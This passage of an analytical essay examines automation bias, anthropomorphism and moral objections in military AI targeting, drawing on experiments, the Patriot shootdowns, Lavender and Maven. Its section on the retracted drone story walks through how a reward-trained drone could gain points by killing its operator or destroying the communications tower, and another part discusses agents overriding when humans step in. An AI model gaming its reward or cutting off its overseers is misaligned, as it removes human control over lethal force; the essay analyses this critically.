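Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did include human advisers. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each plane by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

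People did not simply prefer machines. Among well-tested advisers, the human persuaded more people to switch. Among advisers still in testing, the AI did.

How often people switched their answers on an AI's advice also depended on how much they knew about AI. The rate was about 20 percent among those who knew least, 25 percent among those with a moderate background and 16 percent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while people with none are prone to algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

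Switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that were correct rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The table covers easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide.

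| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice (share of all answers the AI contradicted) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice (share of all answers the AI contradicted) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed the AI when its advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures in the top row look low partly because they are shares of all contradicted answers, including those where the AI was right. The bottom row covers only wrong advice, and the public's rate there is still about a third of the 53 percent estimated for Holbrook's students. The tasks differ in many ways, but being able to check the answer probably explains part of the gap.

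Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Such under-reliance can also kill people, for example if an officer dismisses a correct warning that a building is a school. But this measure of under-reliance is crude, because participants may have kept their answers out of confidence in them rather than distrust of the AI. Kahn and colleagues also cite the USS Vincennes as a case of under-reliance, saying its combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner. But as described earlier, that system could not identify types of aircraft.

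Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but they tested cadets rather than serving officers, and they leave sergeants and mid-career officers to future research. The people who approve strikes have apparently not yet taken part in an experiment of this kind.

Better software may also make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software can still let fewer errors through overall. If a program makes 100 errors in 1,000 and its reviewers miss 20 percent of them, 20 get through. If an improved version makes 10 errors and complacent reviewers miss 80 percent, only 8 get through. But the reviewers now catch a much smaller share of the errors, so an army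 that still relies on them will have little protection if conditions arise that the program can't handle.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown.

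On the night of 22 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the plane's identification transponder and got no reply, most likely because the transponder had lost power. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard the plane.

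The battery's crew had followed their rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence. Much had gone wrong before the crew's minute began:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, so they were very broad.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
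- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms.

The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

A person approved the shot at the Tornado, but the crew had almost no evidence against the computer's classification, and the aircraft's silent transponder seemed to confirm it. The crew had little to base a separate judgement on, so this isn't a clear case of automation bias.

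On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18. According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, investigators found that two batteries had mistaken his plane for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The public summary did not explain why.

A Defense Science Board (2005) task force, which advised the Pentagon, examined the Patriot system as a whole. Patriot operated largely automatically because it was designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. With so many friendly flights for each missile, even a tiny error rate can produce a fatal mistake, as with the scoring of people described earlier. The task force called for more operator control, better identification equipment and data links between air-defence systems.

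Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles, and none of the missiles did any damage. Giving crews more control carries a risk, because a crew that pauses to question whether an anti-radiation missile is real may be killed if it is.

### Lavender and the reported 20-second check

A Patriot crew has a minute to decide because a missile might be coming. Reviewers who choose targets from a list usually face no such deadline, but a long enough list can leave them with even less time for each target.

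In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, the system that scores people in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers he cited said that an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

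If Abraham's sources are right, the check could hardly have worked. An officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 1,000 in about five and a half hours. Roughly 100 of those names would be mistakes, and checking that each target was male would catch only the women among them, not a militant's brother or landlord.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. They believe the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. If commanders had decided to accept weak matches, an officer who approved one was following policy, and training that officer to be more sceptical would change little. Both accounts could be partly true, since a commander who sets a low standard gives reviewers less reason to take their time.

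### Thousands of targets in Iran

The 2026 war on Iran is better documented in some respects. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of targets struck at more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary citing Reuters, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

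The software's contribution to each strike is less clear. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Air Force Times wrote that the system generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and helps identify points of interest. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to displaying it on a map.

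If there are a thousand targets in a day, the time for each depends on how many reviewers there are and how much work they had done beforehand. Twenty people on 12-hour shifts have 240 hours between them, or about 14 minutes per target. Two thousand people would have 24 hours per target. Those team sizes come from the Army's comparison of Maven with the targeting staff of 2003, described earlier, but neither is known to match the staff in this war. If an army uses software both to find more targets and to reduce its staff, both changes cut the time for each target.

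Staff had also prepared some targets long before the war. Their repeated reviews missed the error about the school in Minab, so more time doesn't guarantee a better check. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing that target. If CNN's sources are right that officials ignored warnings about old intelligence, the failure at Minab was close to the opposite of automation bias, because people overrode the warnings to keep up the pace.

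Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. One of these officials, Steven Feldstein, now at the Carnegie Endowment, said armed forces mainly use such systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible. There is no public data on how often reviewers in this war rejected a recommendation, which would be the most direct evidence of whether they were exercising judgement.

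In *Maven's dawn*, a report for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the first uses of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after Maven was introduced, but that alone doesn't show that the software caused the increase.

### When software selects the evidence

An officer with plenty of time and a healthy distrust of machines can still approve a bad strike. Suppose a program merges reports about a rocket launcher in a wood into a summary. It has drone video, an intercepted call and a villager's message that a school bus stops nearby every afternoon. It ranks the message as unreliable and leaves it out. The officer studies the summary, sees no sign of civilians near the launcher and reasonably approves the attack.

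In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026), an ethicist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that AI agents will make this problem much worse. An agent here is a language model connected to tools such as databases and sensors. It plans how to reach a goal, takes a step, checks the result and repeats. Davidovic is mainly concerned with agents that do data fusion, which merges many sources into one picture of the battlefield.

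Engineers had to specify in advance when older fusion software should issue an alert or request human input. An agent can decide this as it runs. Davidovic describes four abilities that make agents useful and argues that each one takes something away from the people in charge.

| Ability | What the agent might do | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send another sensor, or proceed with less certainty, instead of asking an operator | The choice of when a person steps in |
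| Interpretation | Decide whether a video of four vehicles conflicts with a patrol's report of a "small convoy" | The reading of ambiguous evidence |
| Pursuing goals | Break an order to control a sector's airspace into smaller tasks and reorder them | Control over what the order means in practice |
| Memory | Raise a threat level because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush | The ability to tell superior knowledge from a mistake |

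Engineers could write a fixed rule about when the agent must consult a person, but Davidovic argues that the language model would still have to interpret it.

Her argument then relies on a minimum standard for human judgement, which is that a person's judgement must be a meaningful part of the explanation of why this target was hit and not another. The evidence usually explains that choice. If an agent gathered, sorted and interpreted the evidence, the agent's work explains most of the choice, and the person's approval adds little to the explanation.

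Davidovic considers the objection that people exercise judgement beforehand, when they build and test the agent. She accepts that nobody has to decide every step, but thinks an agent that keeps revising its plan ends up too far from anything its developers or commander intended. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. She replies that it makes too many decisions too quickly, so the supervisors would need a second AI to interpret the first. They would then be judging whether the agents were working properly rather than whether to attack.

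The objection closest to current practice is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. She signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

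The comparison explains convincingly where the error came from, but it also shows that the problem is older than AI. In Kabul, analysts had matched a house and a car to an intelligence report, and that match explains the strike better than the final approval does. Commanders have always depended on other people's summaries. Davidovic could answer that an analyst's selection is at least a human judgement, and that a commander can question the analyst. That difference is real, but its size depends on how the system is designed. Her argument is very strong if officers see only a summary and a button, but their judgement can still help explain the outcome if they can open the original video, search the discarded reports and send a drone to look again.

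In the staff-planning test described earlier, most of the language models' failures were omissions, which are the hardest errors for a reviewer to notice. But nobody has shown that agents omit more than an overworked human staff would.

Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have progressed with such agents. There is no public evidence, she writes, that Lattice, a data-fusion platform from the American company Anduril, has a language-model agent at its core. But the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for developing agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

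She thinks a ban is unrealistic. She wants governments to stop relying on human approval where it has no real effect, because it distracts from safeguards that might work better. Her examples include tougher testing, software limits that no language model interprets, and a limit on how far human judgement may be from the outcome.

### Remedies for a weak check

The evidence for training is the most encouraging. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, without rejecting correct advice any more often. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But West Point also selects its students, and the two surveys took place three years apart, so training may not be the whole explanation. The content of the training also matters, since the Patriot crews were taught to trust the system. Practice with realistic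 false alarms would address the gap the British inquiry identified.

Asking people to judge before they see the machine's answer may help somewhat, but it is clearly not enough. Participants in all these experiments judged first, and many of Holbrook's still reversed their decisions. The experiments can't show whether judging first helps, because none included a group that saw the advice first. It might work better to require agreement from a second reviewer who has not seen the recommendation before a strike can go ahead. That reviewer would also need separate evidence, because two people who consult the same outdated database will probably make the same mistake.

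Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced over-reliance on AI, though the task was planning healthy meals. A delay helps most when it brings new information. A delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change. More time with the old entry for the school in Minab would have helped only if somebody had used it to find a recent image.

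Showing users the machine's uncertainty has had mixed results. Holbrook's robot said it could be wrong, and most people still gave in to it. The cadets did respond to reliability, switching in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, while the comparison group from the public hardly distinguished between the two. Confidence scores can also be wrong, as described earlier. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users verify the output for themselves, while simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

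All of these measures take time, so they also require a limit on the number of targets. If an army wants 15 minutes of review per target and has 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts, it can check 960 targets a day. If the software proposes 3,000 a day, the reviewers have only about five minutes for each target. A limit gives up some of the speed that armies buy the software for, and commanders will be tempted to lift it when a war begins.

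An army could also measure how much its reviewers contribute. It could run exercises at the pace it expects in war, plant known errors among the machine's recommendations, and count how many the reviewers catch. It would need to count the correct recommendations they reject as well, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

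## Expecting machines to reason and fail as people do

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a robot that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed to detect people approaching an infantry squad. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the robot to supply its training data. On the seventh, eight Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crossed under a cardboard box, giggling, and one held a fir tree in front of him. Task & Purpose retells the story in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

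The software had learned to detect people walking, which these Marines did not resemble. The failure is surprising because a human sentry who recognises a walking man also knows that men can roll, crouch and carry things, and that cardboard boxes don't move by themselves. The robot had none of this background knowledge, though it is natural to assume that it did. Scharre calls that assumption "mistaking performance for competence". He also cautioned that the test did not show what AI could do by 2023, and newer software might well spot the man behind the tree.

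Anthropomorphic projection means attributing human understanding, motives or patterns of error to a machine. People project understanding when they assume the machine knows why a thing is a target, competence when they assume that a machine which handles hard cases can also handle easy ones, and motive when they treat the machine as something that wants, obeys or rebels. Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people seem more likely to see machines as human when they don't know how a system works, or when it does something unexpected. Soldiers with a new weapon will often be in both situations.

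### What the machine seems to understand

A commander can tell a human sentry to watch the north side of a camp for anyone approaching. If the commander gives that job to DARPA's robot and moves the sentry elsewhere, someone hiding in a box could approach from the north undetected.

Operators can make the same mistake at a screen. When software labels a truck "rocket launcher", an operator may assume that it has ruled out a load of irrigation pipes, as a good analyst would, and that it would react if a school bus pulled up. If a strike then kills a farmer, an investigator may search that day's intelligence for the reason the system judged the truck hostile. But the cause might be that the training images included no trucks carrying pipes, in which case correcting the intelligence would not fix the fault.

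People more easily expect a machine to think as they do when it takes orders in ordinary language. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, imagine a driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay concealed, and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour, the vehicle's message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues compare the vehicle's behaviour with what one would expect of a human subordinate who knows the commander's aim.

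That may be a fair description, but one successful trip doesn't prove it. The same behaviour could come from software that drops any limit whenever the radio fails. On another trip, the limit might be there to keep the vehicle out of a village, and a commander who remembered the first trip as good judgement would have no reason to expect the software to drop it.

### Guessing one ability from another

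Nobody can test a machine on everything, so people watch it do a few things and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the "human generalization function". In their survey, participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from arithmetic to moral philosophy.

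For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether the other would be answered correctly. When they did revise it, they could easily be wrong. Participants who saw a correct answer to a puzzle about footballers swapping positions became more confident about a puzzle with almost the same wording, but the model Llama-2, which had solved the first, failed the second.

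Guesses like these can make a more capable machine perform worse in use than a less capable one. Suppose program A recognises tanks only on open ground. Program B also recognises tanks under camouflage nets, but not on railway wagons. Officers see A fail with nets and use it only on open ground, where it is always right. They see B find tanks under nets, assume that wagons must be easier, and use it everywhere. If the images are split equally between open ground, nets and wagons, B is wrong a third of the time, although it can do everything A can. Vafa and colleagues prove that whenever one model can do everything another can, some pattern of human use will make the more capable model perform worse, unless one of the two is always right or always wrong.

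They also measured how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. If a person gives a model a probability *b* of being right, the score is *b* when the model is right and *α*(1 − *b*) when it is wrong, rescaled so that a perfect forecaster gets 1. *α* sets how heavily errors count. With *α* = 1, a person would use the model whenever they thought it more than 50 percent likely to be right, while with *α* = 99, they would need to be 99 percent sure.

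GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, when errors were penalised lightly, but the worst, 0.379, when they were penalised very heavily. A small model called Alpaca then had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can inspire false confidence where mistakes matter most, though the gap between these last two scores is tiny. At *α* = 99, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the scores mean that people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62 percent chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca roughly 61 percent. It seems more important that people expected both models to succeed more often than not on questions the models got wrong. These expectations are estimates from a program trained on the survey answers, and all eight models are now old.

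### Hard for people, hard for machines?

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) compared ChatGPT 3.5 with people on 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT solved 82 percent of them and people solved 67 percent, and ChatGPT did no worse on the problems that people found hard. It is natural to predict where a machine will fail from what people find difficult, but that would not have worked on this test.

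Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that more people failed. For every additional 10 percent of people who failed a problem, they lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chances by about 3.2 percentage points. Other participants, who were predicting a randomly chosen person's performance, lowered theirs by 6.5 points. People therefore relied on human difficulty about half as much when predicting ChatGPT's performance as when predicting another person's, even though it was no help in predicting ChatGPT's.

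In another experiment, 117 participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. The best policy was therefore to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 percent of participants ended up giving it every problem. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15 percent did, and the share who found the best policy rose from 55 to 73 percent. Giving the AI every problem was a modest mistake, since it would solve about 13.2 problems in 20, compared with about 14.4 under the best policy. Holbrook's drone experiment is consistent with this, since participants trusted the most human-like robot slightly more.

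Projection can also make people reject a good machine. Dreyfuss and Raux studied a chatbot that gives parenting advice and whose answers were mostly very useful. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents some of its real mistakes. All the mistakes were equally useless, but some were easier to understand than others. For example, a confused person who was asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one, but would hardly recommend a brand of baby food. Of the parents who saw the more reasonable mistakes, 49 percent chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who saw the stranger ones.

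A later experiment did not find this effect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the tool failed on easy diagrams and 25 when it failed on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

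The difference may arise because participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made it easy to see where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people will accept an odd pattern of errors once it is clear to them. People rely on calculators, for example, even though calculators are very unlike people. An army could therefore reduce projection by showing operators where a system fails as well as how often, if the failures form a pattern they can learn.

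### Easy questions that strong models still get wrong

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well, because users cannot tell where it is unreliable. The best current evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), for which Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 sets of four that differ only in details such as names or layout. Eighteen models answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly on each of four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers.

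| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If Astra's errors fell at random, it would get through 16 tries without an error only about 70 percent of the time. It does better because it fails the same few questions nearly every time. Its failures are still hard to predict, because failing one question is only a weak sign that a model will fail the others in the set. Among the 12 best models, most sets with any failures had them on just one question. In one set about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. Of the 324 answers to the other three questions, 11 were wrong. Someone who had tested only those three would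 have concluded that the models could handle spatial relations.

Different subjects were also hard for people and for models. People scored lowest on mathematics and rule-following (76 percent) and highest on questions about images (84 percent). Models scored 98 percent on mathematics and rule-following and 83 percent on images. The people answered a larger set of questions, so only the order of the subjects can be compared, not the scores. About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting. Letting a model reason for longer helps much less with images than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its consistency score fell by 42.4 percentage points on the mathematical questions and by 3.1 on the visual ones.

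The position and number of people matter a great deal in a strike. An officer who has read a model's excellent summary of the law on proportionality may assume that the model can also count the people standing beside a truck. A planner who makes that assumption will assign people to check the legal reasoning and leave the counting to the machine. An operator who expects the machine to fail as people do will look hard at the cluttered images and glance at the clear ones. If a miscount leads to disaster, an investigator may think the error too elementary for such a capable system, and look for sabotage or blame the operator for not noticing it.

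*Humanity's First Exam* does not show that people are more reliable than models. Each question was included only if at least one model got it wrong, and Kelly and colleagues removed questions that fewer than three of four people answered correctly. Even so, people got only 90.8 percent of the remaining original questions right, and nobody tested whether they could do so 16 times in a row. The exam also tested general-purpose models on everyday pictures, so its error rates would not carry over to military software. It shows that skill at hard tasks is a poor guide to skill at easy ones, even in the best models of late 2026.

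### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missiles. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* quotes his account. In it, the drone killed its human operator because the operator sometimes told it to spare a missile. When trainers took away points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to communicate with it.

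The story spread around the world, but no such simulation had taken place. On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, added a correction to its website. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation, according to The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator in Air Force Test*.

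The thought experiment still describes a real engineering problem, which has nothing to do with rebellion. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and training strengthens whichever ones score the most points. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator vetoes strikes on three. A drone that obeys scores 7, but one that kills the operator and strikes every site scores 10, so training favours killing the operator. If engineers subtract 5 points for the killing, that score drops to 5, but cutting the radio link still earns 10. Awarding points only for strikes the operator has approved would remove the reward for either action.

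Scharre told DefenseScoop that surprises in reinforcement learning usually come from programs that follow instructions literally or exploit a gap in the scoring, and rarely from a program understanding its situation and turning on its controller. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it could never lose.

Someone who interprets the drone story as a rebellion will look for the wrong remedy. A commander might demand a stronger off switch without changing the scoring, and an operator might watch for signs of defiance that never appear. If an investigator concludes that a drone "disobeyed", people pay less attention to those who decided what it would earn points for. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who helped create Project Maven, thought the retraction made no difference to people who already distrusted the military's use of AI.

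### The vehicle that likes the sergeant

Soldiers can also read affection into a machine's behaviour. In another of their hypothetical cases, Hepworth and colleagues describe a driverless supply vehicle that joins an infantry platoon and stays close to the platoon sergeant unless someone tells it otherwise. It does this because a quirk in its software gives extra weight to familiar data when it chooses which radio beacon to follow, and it has detected the sergeant's beacon most often. The soldiers might conclude that it has bonded with him and treat it like the platoon's dog.

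Hepworth and colleagues call this a benign example, but soldiers who find the behaviour charming are unlikely to report it as a fault. The sergeant might plan on the vehicle following him under fire, and then swap radios with someone. An enemy who copied his beacon could lead the vehicle away. Soldiers might also take risks to rescue it that they would not take for a truck.

Technical knowledge may not prevent attachment. Hawley admits that he doted on simple learning programs he had written and cheered them on as they improved. His enthusiasm faded only somewhat after he rebuilt one program's calculations step by step in a spreadsheet. His experience is a single case and the supply vehicle is imaginary, so neither shows how often attachment changes what soldiers do in combat.

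### Whom people blame for a strike

People's ideas about machines also affect how they assign blame. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, borrows a dilemma from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but the missile would endanger a child. Depending on the version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI decides whether to launch or cancel. The first study recruited 720 people online. The researchers excluded participants who rejected the idea that a machine could make a moral decision, which removed 51 percent of those who read about the drone and 29 percent of those who read about the AI from the analysis.

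The table shows how many of the rest called the decision morally wrong.

| | Cancelled the strike | Launched the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 26% | 15% |
| Drone or AI | 20% | 28% |

Participants also rated blame from 0 to 100. They tended to assign more blame for cancelling than for launching. After the researchers adjusted for this tendency, the pilot got 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the machines got 7.2 points less. The results for the drone and the AI were similar. A second study of 549 people, which compared only the pilot and the AI, found the same pattern with a gap of 9.6 points each way, though the effects in both studies were small.

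The later studies found no sign that people hold machines to a different standard. Asked beforehand what the pilot, drone or AI should do, participants favoured launching about equally strongly for all three. Malle and colleagues think the difference in blame comes from the excuses people allow. In their view, people see the pilot as part of a chain of command, so following an approved plan excuses him and departing from it counts against him. In the third study, they told some participants that the commanders had given the pilot full authority to decide. His extra blame for cancelling then fell from over 20 points to 8.5, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Calling the drone "autonomous" only once also made the difference between pilot and drone too small for the study to detect.

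If real investigators and the public react as the participants did, a pilot who calls off an approved strike because of a child can expect more blame than a machine would get for the same choice. That would discourage the intervention that human review is supposed to make possible. However, the participants were online workers who spent a few minutes on a hypothetical case.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people readily judge a machine by what it "knows". Their 513 participants read about an employee, a company or a robot using a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater, either knowing about the pollution or not. Participants' ratings of how wrong the action was depended mainly on that knowledge, which mattered about equally for all three.

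That standard is hard to apply to real targeting software. In the case of the school in Minab, the answer to whether "the system knew" would differ between the program that held the analyst's note and the target database. It is more useful to ask who was responsible for connecting the program and the database. Whether a machine could ever deserve blame is a separate moral issue.

### Where human terms work

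Some researchers recommend thinking about language models in human terms. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many different characters from the text it trains on, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a person using a chatbot is talking to something like a character in a story. Since people wrote most of the training text, knowledge of people should help to predict what the character does.

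Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the same work, notes that the company's model Claude expresses distress when it gets stuck or when users repeatedly press it to behave unethically. Claude also once promised to deliver snacks to employees in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Someone who thought of Claude as a friendly colleague could have predicted such an offer, but would have been wrong to expect Claude to carry it out. Thinking of a model in human terms may help predict its tone and choices quite well while overstating what it can do or perceive. *The persona selection model* also leaves open whether something other than the Assistant might direct some of a model's behaviour.

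About 8 percent of the machines' wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* came from solving the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepting a false premise, without noticing what had changed. People made similar mistakes. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty.

Warnings against projection can go too far, because distrusting machines can also lead to deaths. The West Point cadets rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, and the captain of the USS Vincennes might have held his fire if he had relied only on his ship's computer. Suppose a program checks target lists for schools and catches nine out of ten schools that the database has mislabelled, but occasionally marks an empty car park as a school. A person who made that mistake would seem incompetent, but if officers switch the program off for that reason, they also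 lose its warnings about real schools.

The analogy with people works better for some machines than for others. It is nearly useless for an image classifier, whose errors depend on its training data and sensor. It gives a reasonable first guess about how a language model will respond to a request or an argument, but a poor one about whether the model can count or will give the same answer twice.

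A description of a machine in human terms can also be accurate for months and then fail, because it happens to match the real mechanism only under ordinary conditions. "It likes the sergeant" correctly predicts where the supply vehicle will go on most days. To test this explanation, the platoon could give the sergeant's beacon to someone else and see whom the vehicle follows.

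## Moral objections to leaving the decision to a machine

Some philosophers think it would be wrong to let a weapon choose whom to kill even if tests one day showed that it made fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers do, as Arkin hopes. Such objections are called deontological, meaning they hold that certain acts are wrong even when those acts would have the best results. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins count an objection as deontological only if it would still rule out a weapon that achieved a just aim with the fewest casualties on all sides. Complaints about inaccurate classifiers don't qualify, because engineers might fix the classifiers.

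*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that there are strong moral reasons to develop these weapons, which any objection would have to outweigh. So it matters how strong each objection is, as well as whether it is sound.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections that they intend to hold for any future machine. The first is a general version of the argument that rules cannot replace judgement. The philosopher John Danaher sets it out in a commentary, *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015):

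1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules.
2. Nobody can do that.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has well-known defenders, including John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however carefully someone drafted a moral code, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong. Danaher disputes the first premise, because a program can learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules. That reply has become stronger since 2015, because language models now do much of their legal reasoning this way. Purves and his co-authors could still say that a machine that reaches the right verdict is only imitating judgement.

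Their second objection therefore allows that the machine may choose its targets well:

1. Whoever decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons, for example because the target is a fighter who threatens others.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and these probably require consciousness.
3. Machines have no such states.
4. Therefore a machine that decides to kill does not do so for the right reasons, which counts against letting it decide.

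To support the first premise, Purves and colleagues discuss a racist soldier and a sociopathic soldier who fight within the rules. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to war. Some sociopaths inevitably get into armies, but it would be worse for a government to choose to deploy large numbers of them, and Purves and colleagues compare adopting autonomous weapons to that choice.

The unease may have another source, though. A commander who learned that a sniper hated the enemy's ethnic group would probably remove him, largely for fear that he would one day shoot a prisoner. If the commander knew that the sniper would never do so, the remaining complaint would be about the sniper's character. The enemy gunner he shoots is a lawful target for any soldier, and the sniper's enjoyment does not make the shot unlawful under IHL.

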